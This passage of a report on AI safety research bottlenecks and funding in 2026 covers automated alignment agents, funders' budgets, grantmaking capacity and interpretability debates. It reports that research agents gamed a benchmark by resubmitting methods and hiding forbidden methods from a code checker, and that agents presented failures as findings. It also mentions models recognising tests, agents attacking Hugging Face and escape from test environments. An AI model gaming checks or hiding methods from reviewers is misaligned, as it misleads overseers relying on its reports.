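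People had also made the most important choices before the agents started. They decided which faults mattered, found benchmarks for them, checked the benchmarks and kept one hidden. Chen and colleagues suggest dividing future work in the same way, with people building the tests, agents searching for methods and people refining the best ones. These agents couldn't work on a fault that nobody had noticed, because it would have no benchmark.

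In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to correct all ten faults in an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the Opus model scored 65% on a behavioural test, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The early version had already had some alignment training, and the test covered only those ten faults.

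### Automated researchers with an open question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a task with no score to improve. They took the central question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect changes in tabular data that make a model's predictions unreliable. An agent worked on each question, and a researcher who wrote the original paper then reviewed the result.

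The agents again used Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and separate credit for experiments. They read the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with hardly any human help. The organisers fixed one software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft. Most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had underestimated the agents' engineering and expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

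Both reviewers rejected the papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were sensible and similar to their own early ones. But the agents tested ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up too soon when an idea ran into difficulty, and presented the failures as findings. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours and then argued that no approach of that kind could work, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

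An AI reviewer did criticise the agents' drafts. It never recommended accepting one, and it found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. But it listed serious faults alongside trivial ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims, never by starting again. The reviewer's verdicts don't prove that AI reviewers can judge research, since both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

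Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the work, and they had already answered the question their own way, so they may have been harsher than usual. The agents also had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. When they repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the agent found better data but made most of the same mistakes, and spent its $3,000 in just over two days. They plan to test newer models, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5, and the result may not last.

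### Why checking becomes scarce

Both experiments show that agents can do the engineering in AI research, and that they do well when people have already defined success. The results seem to conflict on research taste, since the agents in the first experiment did as well without human direction as with it, while those in the second badly needed it. Feedback probably explains the difference. For two of the ten faults, Chen's agents switched from one kind of training to another when the second scored better. Kirgis's agents ignored written criticism that pointed to the same need to change direction. A good benchmark replaces some of a supervisor's work by showing when to give up on an idea.

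Making such a benchmark takes taste, because someone has to decide what counts as progress and prevent the agents from gaming it. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, and in some of the others it tried to hide a forbidden method from the program that approved its code. None of the methods they reported came from these attempts. But the system that confirmed cases of cheating was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed others.

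Much of alignment research has no benchmark. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research could therefore fail even if the problem has a solution and the agents aren't trying to sabotage the work. The agents could make systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and a developer would then release a dangerous system, believing it was safe. More research increases this risk if checking doesn't also improve.

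For example, suppose agents produce 100 results, of which 10 are correct, and a reviewer accepts 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. The reviewer accepts 9 correct results and 9 wrong ones. If the agents produce 1,000 results of the same quality, the reviewer will accept 90 of each. Half of the accepted results will still be wrong, and other researchers could hardly build on them. A reviewer who accepted only 1% of the wrong results would cut the wrong share to about 9%, which is low enough for others to build on the results.

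Good checking takes a lot of expert time. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because each needed a reviewer who already knew the question well and could spend days on the review. Spending an hour on each of the 1,601 methods in Chen's experiment would take one person about 40 working weeks. The people who can do this checking are largely the senior researchers who are already too busy to supervise, so automation could increase the demand for their time even if the agents need no mentoring.

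Automation could also reduce the number of people who ever become senior. Iterators develop research taste by running many experiments and seeing which ones matter, and employers expect to hand that work over to AI. An organisation saves money by using an agent instead of a junior, but the field loses someone who might have been able to check the agent's work five years later. No single employer has much reason to pay to train juniors, particularly if they may leave for an AI company, so their training will probably depend on donors.

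## Deciding what to fund when money stops being scarce

Donors who might pay to train junior researchers have far more to spend than when MATS began its interviews, though some smaller projects still can't get $30,000. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, more than twice its total for 2024. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports these figures and names staff time as Coefficient Giving's main constraint.

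### What funders expect to give in 2026

Manifund compares 13 funders in its bulletin, which it last updated on 1 November. Many of the figures are its own best guesses.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises rich donors | $60M | $200M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35M | $64M |
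| Nine others | $62M | $338M |
| Total | $566M | $1,852M |

The total more than triples, though it includes some money twice, for example when Coefficient Giving donates to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that also makes grants. The 13 funders are also not all independent of each other. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of Coefficient Giving's money. Moskovitz also provided $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, and he is one of the first donors to Lightcone Commons, a new grant platform.

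Other totals for the same funders differ because they cover different things. Coefficient Giving puts its 2025 total at $351 million, which covers technical safety, security and field-building. Manifund gets $409 million by adding up the published grants of two funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks in general.

Coefficient Giving says it is on track to commit more than $1 billion to the same AI work in 2026, and it had already given over $150 million to biosecurity by September. Yet TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expected it to give away $2 billion in total, with about half going to global health. If all the figures count the same thing, that leaves about $1 billion for everything else, which is less than the AI and biosecurity figures combined. The mismatch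 may arise because a commitment can cover several years. The AI total for 2026 includes more than $70 million for Redwood Research over two years, and perhaps $68 million for the research group Epoch AI over three. An estimate of the field's spending in 2026 should include only part of each.

The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is a guess based on the $130 million in grants it was finalising in June. Its resilience programme also covers biological threats and young people, so a narrow definition of AI safety would give a lower number. Longview's $200 million comes from a recruitment page it has taken down, and Longview has since said only that 2026 will be "substantially bigger" than 2025. SFF's figure is firmer, though SFF has already revised it down slightly.

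### What Anthropic's listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading in late 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Many of its roughly 5,300 employees are also newly rich, and the company matches their gifts of shares. But many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and nobody knows how much of this wealth will go to AI safety. Charities for poor households and for wild animals are preparing for the same donors.

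Anthropic announced a separate plan in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). If stockholders approve, it will commit 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing price, to a new fund. The board can add another 2% for each 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The uses it mentions are donations to non-profits, payments to particular groups of people and help for workers who lose out to AI. Anthropic keeps its safety research in-house, so independent safety groups may not get much of the $75 billion.

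So far, the listing has affected plans more than grants. Coefficient Giving is preparing for a wave of new donations by helping groups expand early. It reasons that organisations need time to hire, so money they receive today is worth more than money they receive in two years.

### Too few people to make grants

According to a quick, low-confidence estimate from March 2026, the equivalent of 30 to 60 people working full time investigate and recommend AI safety grants worldwide. If they handled all the money in Manifund's table for 2026, each would be responsible for $31 million to $62 million.

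In May, Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of Coefficient Giving's AI teams, argued for hiring more grantmakers in *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026). He expected a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in their first year. Without that hire, the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

If so, the field loses a year, and the grantmaker's value depends on how much that delay matters. Suppose waiting a year makes a grant 20% less useful. Granting $30 million one year sooner is then worth about $6 million, or $3 million if other funders would have paid for half of the grants on time. Both figures are far above a salary, but they are a fifth and a tenth of the sum in the job advert.

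Scott Alexander, a blogger who has evaluated grants for SFF, doubted that the money had to wait. He named five established groups, including METR and Apollo Research, that he thought could each use another $10 million. SFF hires evaluators like him for a month or two to direct millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money. He argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving could do the same, and if it doesn't, SFF should stop.

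Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a good group might still want money. They point to different shortages.

| Why the group still wants money | What is scarce |
|---|---|
| It is trying to find funders other than Coefficient Giving | Independent money |
| It could do some good with more, but not enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard | Very good uses of money |
| It has only recently become able to spend more, and Coefficient Giving can't recheck every grantee every few months | Grantmakers' time |
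| It is waiting for Coefficient Giving to consider a renewal | Grantmakers' time |

Hiring more grantmakers would deal with the last two. It would not directly address the first, and it would help with the second only if the new staff found or created better projects. Muehlhauser expected most of the new staff time on his team to go into working out what the field lacks, outlining an organisation to provide it and finding a founder. This work takes far longer per dollar granted than answering applications, which he thought was nearly all that SFF did.

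SFF's 2026 round offers evidence for both sides. Twelve part-time recommenders helped allocate $63 million, more than twice the top of SFF's estimate, across 115 grants, so temporary evaluators can help distribute a lot of money. But the chief executive of the company that runs the process admitted that it had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and that some applications they had recommended went unfunded. Part-time evaluators still need experienced people to run the process.

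In an older comment, Favaloro, a grantmaker at what was then Open Philanthropy, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had limited its technical safety grants. But when his team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. So a new grantmaker who only read applications would have had little to approve.

Grantmakers are also hard to add quickly. Muehlhauser said that generalist roles often suited recent graduates, but that his organisation could hire only so many before it needed more experienced managers. Grantmaking therefore has the same shortage of supervisors as research.

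Coefficient Giving has meanwhile got more out of its existing staff. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Twelve days after its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million to help him set up an institute. Its grants are also larger, and most of the grants above $20 million that it has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. Large grants save a grantmaker time, but they favour groups that the grantmaker already knows.

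### Paying for results instead of choosing applicants

Some critics think hiring more grantmakers will never be enough. As long as a person has to study each proposal, they argue, the work grows with the number of grants, and even tripling the staff would leave the field unprepared for billions of dollars. They would rather have funders name a result and pay whoever achieves it. The Ansari X Prize, for example, offered $10 million to the first private team to fly to space twice in two weeks in a craft that could carry three people. By 2004, 26 teams had spent more than $100 million trying to win it.

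Anyone could see whether the craft had flown, but a prize for an honest AI system would need judges who could tell honesty from a good imitation. Those judges would mostly be the same experts grantmakers already consult. A prize avoids the need to choose applicants, but someone has to write the rules and check claims. This is worthwhile only if claims are easier to check than proposals are to judge. Prizes also pay out only after the work is done, so people without savings or an employer may be unable to compete.

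SFF has chosen a target that people can observe. It offers $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between leading AI companies, in which the companies help check one another for security risks such as a model escaping from a test environment. Jaan Tallinn, SFF's founding donor, will contribute at least $5 million. A judge can see whether an inspection took place, but needs more expertise to decide whether it was thorough.

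Small grants need less investigation. By 1 November, BlueDot Impact had made 1,276 of them, nearly all in 2026, for a total of about $9 million. It takes an average of five days to decide on grants of up to $20,000, and 12 days for larger ones that help people move into the field. This suggests that a funder can standardise small grants. But at BlueDot's average of about $7,200 per grant, giving away $1 billion would take about 140,000 grants.

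### A scenario with $20 billion waiting

In *AI safety philanthropic capital*, the forum user PierreChuzeville (2026) tried to estimate how much money is coming and how much of it the field could use. PierreChuzeville published the model in July, before Anthropic's listing, and called it a scenario rather than a forecast. It starts with the assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders, then accounts for when they can sell their shares, how much they pay out each year and what fraction goes to AI safety, strictly defined.

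In the central case, annual funding jumps from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028 and then stays level until 2035. The 2028 figure is 31 times the $0.22 billion the model uses for 2025. The field's absorptive capacity, the amount it can responsibly spend, is only $0.92 billion in 2028, or 4.2 times the 2025 figure. Between 2028 and 2032, the field receives about $20 billion more than it can use. Capacity catches up with funding in 2033, and by 2035 it is more than twice the funding.

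The starting figure is doubtful because Coefficient Giving alone committed $351 million in 2025, more than the model's figure for the whole field. The strict definition of safety may explain part of the difference, since it might leave out security or training. A higher baseline wouldn't change the dollar amounts projected for 2028, but it would reduce the growth. Funding would be about 19 times as high, instead of 31, with a baseline of $351 million, and 12 times as high with Manifund's total of $566 million.

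The estimate of capacity matters more. Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, which is above the model's estimate of what the whole field can use in 2028. That estimate is too low unless Coefficient Giving's grantees take several years to spend the money or spend some of it badly.

Between 2028 and 2035, the model's capacity grows by an average of about 49% a year. The following table simplifies this to 49% every year. The backlog in the first row is slightly higher than PierreChuzeville's because capacity grows less evenly in the original model.

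| Usable in 2028 | Arriving each year | Backlog by the end of 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| $0.92B | $6.84B | $22B |
| $2B | $6.84B | $11B |
| $0.92B | $3.42B | $6B |
| $2B | $3.42B | $2B |

Doubling capacity and halving the donations are both well within the range of reasonable guesses, and together they nearly eliminate the backlog.

How much money AI safety receives depends heavily on what a few people choose to support. In the model, Anthropic's founders have $78 billion, of which safety receives $3.68 billion a year, or 4.7%. The OpenAI Foundation has $222 billion, of which safety receives $3.17 billion a year, or 1.4%. If both paid out a tenth of their assets each year, safety would be getting 47% of the founders' giving and 14% of the foundation's. If the founders gave safety 20% of that payout instead, their contribution would fall to about $1.6 billion. Each additional percentage point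 of Anthropic that the founders own adds $326 million a year, about one and a half times the model's figure for the whole field in 2025.

Some of these assumptions are already out of date because of the listing. The founders' pledges are worth $112 billion, more than the pool in the model, and their money could arrive before 2028. If their $3.68 billion a year started in 2027, when capacity would be about $0.6 billion, the backlog would grow by roughly another $3 billion unless the field also learned to use the money earlier.

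The model's limit is also stricter than most real limits. If returns are logarithmic, doubling the budget only halves what an extra dollar achieves, so some donors might reasonably spend beyond the limit, especially if they expect dangerous systems soon. Others could invest the money and wait, or spend it on increasing capacity. The case for training supervisors and grantmakers in 2027 holds if there is a good chance that money will grow faster than the supply of people who can use it, even without a $20 billion backlog.

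### From diagnosis to programme

Coefficient Giving has acted on the view that the field lacks people to start organisations. In September 2026 it launched Project Tailwind, a call for founders of ambitious safety initiatives. *About Project Tailwind* calls top talent "the bottleneck to progress" and compares AI with aviation, which has certification authorities and accident investigators. Coefficient Giving is also using talent scouts, paying a bounty for successful referrals and holding pitch days with other organisations to find founders.

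Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out three levels of funding:

| Stage | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2M | Develop and test an idea and build a team over 9 to 18 months |
| Seed | $2M to $20M | Launch and expand an organisation over 18 to 36 months |
| Scale | $20M to $200M or more | Back an exceptional founding team, or help a proven group grow or start a new programme |

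Founders can apply for the next stage after three months if the work is going well. This suits an uncertain field because Coefficient Giving can learn from a small grant before making a large one. The funder also tells applicants to talk to existing groups first, since some ideas would do better as a new team inside one of them.

Whether Tailwind eases a bottleneck depends partly on where the founders come from. A founder who leaves a product team at an AI company adds a leader to the field, but one who leaves a safety non-profit may leave its junior staff without the supervisor they depended on. Tailwind also needs grantmakers' time, which Coefficient Giving is short of. It doesn't expect to answer every submission, and it automatically rejects those that seem to be written by AI or that don't directly concern catastrophic risks from AI.

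Grantmaking.ai, a small programme housed at Manifund, by contrast had more endorsed projects than it could fund. In a round that closed in July 2026, it divided $1 million among 33 of 581 applications, an average of about $30,000 each. Reviewers endorsed 91 applications. If all 33 grants went to endorsed projects, another 58 endorsed projects received nothing, and funding them at the same average would have taken about $1.8 million more. That is less than 0.2% of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026. The reviewers had already done their work, but the money was held elsewhere. A donor with a few million dollars might achieve more by funding projects on a list like this than by starting another search.

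Lightcone Commons tries to connect donors with evaluated projects. It runs on software descended from SFF's system and expected its first round to distribute about $45 million. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* explains that donors to a charity would rather give last, unlike investors in a company, who want to buy early. If somebody else gives first, donors can keep their money for causes that only they support.

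Under its solution, donors who want the same project split the cost in proportion to what each is giving in that round. If one donor is giving $10 million and another $5 million, and both want a project that costs $300,000, the first pays $200,000 and the second $100,000. Within the round, neither gains by waiting for the other to pay. But donors can see the applications and almost all the evaluations before they commit any money, and they can leave at any time, so a donor could still work out what the others are likely to fund and stay out of the round.

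The platform also pays evaluators 2% of the money that donors allocate on their advice, and Lightcone Commons takes another 3%. On $45 million, the 15 evaluators would receive $900,000, an average of $60,000 each. The fee should attract more evaluators, but it rewards them for persuading donors, and it may take years to find out whether the projects worked. Donors can at least inspect the records of past recommendations.

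The UK AI Security Institute has taken a different approach with its Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences. The fund pays for alignment research from several disciplines, such as complexity theory, economics and cognitive science. This makes sense if the bottleneck is good ideas and nobody knows where they will come from.

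Funding several disciplines also makes it less likely that every project fails for the same reason. Suppose ten projects each have a 5% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%. If they all rely on one assumption that has a 50% chance of being true, and each project has a 10% chance of success if it holds, the figure drops to about 33%. The gain from variety is modest, and it disappears if the unfamiliar disciplines produce weaker projects. Researchers new to alignment also need someone to explain the problem to them, which takes time from the busiest experts.

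Scott Alexander is trying to make grantmakers' judgement easier to copy. In October 2026 he asked people who know AI and grantmaking to weight about 80 possible accomplishments in AI safety. He wants to model parts of grantmaking and perhaps one day automate them. The survey was still open that month, so funders had no results to use.

As a check, a second version asks people to predict how Alexander would answer. People's own answers differ because they have different views and because choosing numbers is hard, which adds noise. When they all predict the same person's answers, the differences due to their own views should mostly disappear. If the variance of their predictions were 60% of the variance of their own answers, for example, different views would explain about 40% of the variance in their own answers. People who know little about Alexander's views would make the noise look larger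 than it is.

Even with precise weights for the value of each accomplishment, a funder would still have to estimate what each would cost and how much a grant would raise the chance of achieving it. The funder also couldn't simply add up the weights when one accomplishment depends on another, as a law requiring tests for deception depends on a reliable test.

### Where money is still short

Large totals hide restrictions on how the money can be used. Nvidia has promised compute worth $250 million over five years for research on the safety and security of AI agents in the UK. The compute may remove a shortage of chips, but a research group can't use it to pay a supervisor.

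Political work is another example, because Anthropic says none of its shares in the new fund will pay for lobbying or political giving in any country. A group campaigning for a law on AI training would need another funder, perhaps Tallinn, whose priorities include speed limits and liability laws for AI. The Long-Term Future Fund, an older source of small grants, closed in August 2026, partly because of institutional friction over policy-related grants and grants to individuals. It had made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024 but only 20 in 2025.

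Anthropic's restriction covers politics and doesn't extend to criticism of AI companies. But a group investigating Anthropic would have to ask for money from a fund that Anthropic owns outright, and accepting it would make favourable findings harder to believe. The Astralis Foundation avoids this problem by taking no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient Giving says that by default it donates its stakes in for-profit AI companies to a malaria charity, to keep its policy grants independent of how well those companies do.

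Such independence will become harder to pay for if the new money comes mainly from AI companies. Both sources of money in PierreChuzeville's model come from them, so a critic who refused money from people with a stake in OpenAI or Anthropic would receive none of the $6.84 billion a year, and could be short of money while the rest of the field had far too much.

Money is also unevenly spread between countries. Of the 13 funders that Manifund profiles, only Astralis lists China among its main concerns. It funds safety work and international cooperation in Asia, but the roughly $100 million it planned to give in 2026 also covers its work in Europe. None of the profiles describes a Chinese foundation, though an English-language bulletin may omit some local donors. Chinese companies and the government can pay for research, but a Chinese researcher who wants to be independent of both seems to have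 few places to apply and may have difficulty accepting foreign money. A donor could do more in China by backing someone with the contacts to fund independent researchers there than by adding to a fund in California.

Much of the expected money also depends on the price of AI shares. TNW argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on how highly investors value them. Redwood Research, which helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, relied on a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient Giving. That money came mostly from a Facebook fortune, so the argument applies more to future donations than to the Redwood grant. If Anthropic's shares lost half their value, the founders' pledges would fall from $112 billion to $56 billion. The shares could fall just after a serious accident, when the field would most need people to investigate.

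Something similar happened to effective altruists when FTX collapsed. A research group can limit the danger by asking for several years of funding at once, keeping some of it in reserve, and not hiring permanent staff based only on a pledge. Donors who already hold cash can help by making their longest commitments to groups that can't accept money from AI companies.

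## Choosing a research topic by what is limiting

A donor can divide a budget among twenty groups, but most researchers can work on only one or two topics at a time. Knowing what limits the field isn't enough for a researcher to choose a topic, because they may be badly suited to removing that limit, or somebody else may be about to remove it.

Personal fit is how well a particular person would do on a topic compared with a typical qualified researcher. Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative they give up. In *What I would do if I wasn't at ARC Evals*, a researcher at an organisation that tests AI models listed nine other projects worth pursuing, including ambitious interpretability, grantmaking and bringing senior researchers into the field. Since one person couldn't have done all nine, the opportunity cost of staying in the job was what the best one would have achieved.

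### Turning a diagnosis into a choice

Let V be the good that a typical qualified researcher would do in a year on a topic. Let f be the person's fit, where 1 is typical, and let q be the chance that a typical researcher would do the work if this person didn't. The person then adds

V × (f − q)

and should choose the topic if this is more than they would add elsewhere. Here is an invented example for someone with several years' experience of interpretability:

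| Topic | V | f | q | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 10 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 6.0 |
| Measuring whether models recognise tests | 12 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 8.4 |
| Theory of debate | 20 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 8.0 |

The field most needs work on debate, and interpretability suits this researcher best, but they would add most by measuring whether models recognise tests. The choice is close, because if their fit for theory were 0.55 instead of 0.5, they would add 9 units there and should switch. They could test their fit for theory by spending only a month trying to prove something.

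The formula leaves out what the other researcher does instead. If that person would do 5 units of good elsewhere, the totals become 10.5, 10.9 and 8.5, and interpretability is nearly as good as measuring test recognition. But where hundreds of people apply for each job, those who miss out may not find other safety work, so the original figures may be more accurate.

Fit can also improve. If a year of study raised the researcher's fit for theory from 0.5 to 1, they would then add 18 units a year instead of 8.4 and make up for the lost year in less than eleven months.

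A team can apply the same reasoning to its own project, but the bottleneck may change. Dan Braun, an interpretability researcher, estimated that better software tools alone could make his research three to five times as fast. About two months later, he thought 6 to 12 months of progress on tools might make his current work only 1.5 to 2 times as fast. He had moved from toy models to real ones, so his experiments took longer to run and their results were harder to judge. Writing code had become less of a bottleneck than deciding which experiments were worth running.

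### Interpretability and the work it displaced

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network produces its answers. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told Robert Wiblin that the field was trying to be the biology of AI, because training, like evolution, doesn't select for things that people can understand. Researchers pursuing its ambitious form hope to understand a model well enough to tell whether it is deceiving them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that recent advances might let people succeed at this before models become overwhelmingly powerful. If he is right, a large share of AI safety effort could reasonably go to this work.

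*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how Nanda's team moved away from reverse-engineering whole models and towards proxy tasks in 2025. Proxy tasks are problems in today's models that resemble the dangerous ones and let researchers measure whether a method works.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of stopping Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognising that it was being tested. Sonnet 4.5 was one of the best available stand-ins for the future models that matter most. Ordinary retraining often solves such problems, but here it would need test data realistic enough to fool the model, which is very hard to make. Interpretability researchers were well placed to try something else because they already knew how to work with a model's internals.

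The best method was a steering vector, a pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. The field had put an enormous amount of work into sparse autoencoders, a more elaborate tool for breaking that activity into concepts, but the steering vector did better. This is evidence that some of that work went into the wrong tool, though the people who succeeded used skills they had learned in the same field.

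*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that this standard selects the wrong research. Interpretability takes extra work, but the pragmatic programme compares it with simpler methods that don't use the model's internals. The projects that survive are those that improve a metric, whether or not anyone understands the model better. This is a good reason to exempt some research from the comparison, but not all of it, because researchers who never have to beat a simpler method can work for years without learning that theirs is useless.

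In 2026 Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, went further in a reply to a post by Braun, saying that interpretability had probably been pretty bad for AI safety overall because of what its researchers could have done instead. He also thought its air of ambition had made the research worse, and wished people had become pragmatic sooner or been more careful about claiming progress towards their ambitious goals.

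Whether he is right about what the field lost depends on what those researchers would otherwise have done. Suppose 100 people each did 3 units of good in interpretability and could have done 5 in other safety work. The field then lost 200 units. But if 40 of them would not have worked on AI safety without interpretability, the other 60 would have produced 300 units elsewhere, the same as all 100 produced in interpretability, and the field lost nothing. Interpretability gives quick feedback and is fairly easy for machine learning researchers to enter, so it may well have attracted people whom more abstract work would not.

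### Braun's case for ambition

In his post, Braun thanked people who had taken risks on ambitious safety research that hadn't worked out. He wished the median researcher would choose much more ambitious problems, and thought jobs and funding pushed people towards less ambitious ones. He considered work ambitious if it attempted fundamental problems whose solution would greatly improve our ability to control AI. His examples were some interpretability research, the theory of deep learning, agent foundations (the mathematical study of what an agent is and how it reasons) and Steven Byrnes's research on brain-like AI. He didn't count applying an existing interpretability tool to a new problem. He guessed Byrnes could earn at least ten times as much by doing less ambitious safety work at an AI company.

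*The Field of AI Alignment*, an essay from December 2024, had made a harsher version of this complaint. It claimed that most safety researchers choose easy problems over plausible bottlenecks, and compared them to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there.

Shlegeris didn't object to every ambitious project. He was glad that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had tried its theoretical programme, whether or not it succeeded, but couldn't think of any ambitious direction for which he wanted stronger incentives. Others in the thread raised more practical difficulties:

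- The median safety researcher is probably new to the field, and perhaps to research, and shouldn't be much more ambitious yet. Braun agreed that narrow projects were valuable, especially for new researchers.
- Ambition can make research worse by putting people off interesting questions that they don't yet know how to scale up.
- Only a few dozen people can seriously judge many of these proposals, and they tend to have strong opinions and little time.

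Another commenter asked what could change the incentives. Braun said that he didn't know much about current grantmaking, but that the top interpretability researchers could handle far more questions about funding proposals than they get. If he is right, funders could get more proposals judged, at least in interpretability, just by asking these researchers more often.

A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving also disputed how strongly funding discourages ambition. Over the previous year, the organisation had granted about $40 million to people using mathematical methods to seek stronger assurances of safety, which is more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to all causes in 2025. The grantmaker didn't claim this was enough, and Braun had never said such work was impossible to fund. His point about pay still holds, because a funded theorist may be giving up most of what a company would offer.

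### What evidence could decide

One useful test would be to plant hidden faults in a set of models and give two groups of researchers equal budgets to find them. One group could examine the models' internals, and the other could see only the models' answers. If the first group found more faults, interpretability would have proved useful for that task. This still wouldn't show that the ambitious programme produces understanding, as its proponents claim. To show that, researchers should have to use their explanation of a model to predict how it will behave in situations that nobody has tried.

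The trend over several years matters more than the first result. The earlier discussion *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* noted that existing methods explained little of models' performance. It also found no convincing explanation of how they would solve core problems such as detecting deception. It still judged the field a reasonable bet for some resources, because a method that is far from useful can slowly become more powerful.

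A lack of successes so far is weaker evidence against ambitious research than it seems. Suppose an ordinary project is worth 1 unit and an ambitious one that succeeds is worth 100. If ambitious projects succeed 2% of the time, they are worth twice as much as ordinary ones on average, but there is still a 36% chance that 50 in a row will fail. If they succeed only 0.5% of the time, they are worth half as much as ordinary ones, and the chance of 50 failures is 78%. Seeing 50 failures should therefore only about double someone's odds that the success rate is 0.5% rather than 2%. Partial results, such as a theorem that other researchers start using, would settle the question sooner.

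### Resolution's bet on theory and automation

Resolution is a new non-profit that launched under the name Sequent. Its founders include Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, whose alignment team ran the Alignment Project, and Daniel Murfet, who left a tenured post in pure mathematics to study how neural networks learn. Resolution has organised itself around what it thinks is holding back AI safety research. It argues that the experiments at AI companies are unlikely to give anyone confidence in a superintelligent system before it exists. It believes that the companies' safety research has narrowed to too few approaches, and that non-profits working on theory have not yet changed how anyone trains the largest models.

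Resolution's answer is to combine rigorous theory with large-scale automated research. One aim is to prove that, with enough training and data, a method such as debate would reduce the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level. Such proofs exist for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution doesn't expect to produce one for them. It hopes to prove results under simplifying assumptions, and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible.

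Theory could also help with the shortage of people to check automated research. In the earlier example, a reviewer checked 100 results from agents and accepted 9 correct ones and 9 wrong ones. If a second check were just as accurate but made different mistakes, about 8 correct results and 1 wrong one would pass both. Resolution proposes using proofs and experiments as two such checks. The gain would be smaller if they shared mistakes, for example by relying on the same bad definition. Resolution calls good definitions perhaps the hardest part of mathematics, and says that automation may not work in time.

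Resolution wants to house many approaches in one organisation because progress on one can depend on another. For example, honesty might be a winning strategy under the rules of debate but one that no practical training method reaches, and work on learning theory might reveal this. If separate groups share ideas only every six months and superintelligence is three years away, they have about six chances to correct each other.

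In July 2026 Coefficient Giving backed this plan with its largest AI safety grant. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the base is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on hiring success and compute needs. The base includes a small budget for grants to other researchers and for shared community infrastructure. The money will pay for salaries well above non-profit norms, AI systems to help with reasoning, and small and medium-sized experiments, but not for large training runs. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation.

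Both conditions concern whether Resolution can use the money. It could meet them even if its research failed, so meeting them would be little evidence that the diagnosis was right. Resolution plans to seek larger sums from other funders once it has shown that partly automated research works, and that may be a better test. The money could be well spent even if the theory fails, because Resolution also aims to find evidence of why alignment is hard, and wants to be free to say so loudly.

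Resolution acknowledges that its plan may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers elsewhere by recruiting them, and it doesn't plan to take on people who need substantial mentoring. In the earlier example of 100 juniors and 15 supervisors, losing one supervisor would cut the field's output from 75 to about 72. A supervisor who moves to Resolution would have to produce more than 3 units there for the field to gain.

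### When everyone follows the same diagnosis

A correct diagnosis can become wrong once enough people act on it. Suppose 20 researchers work on a topic with logarithmic returns, where the next person adds 120/R units and R is the number already there. The next person would add 6 units, compared with 3 in other work, so moving looks clearly better. That advantage disappears at 40 researchers. If 60 people read the same report and all move, there will be 80, and the next person would add only 1.5 units.

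| Researchers who move | Gained on the new topic | Given up elsewhere | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 83 | 60 | +23 |
| 60 | 166 | 180 | −14 |

With 60 moves, the field does worse than if nobody had moved, although each person was right about the topic when they decided.

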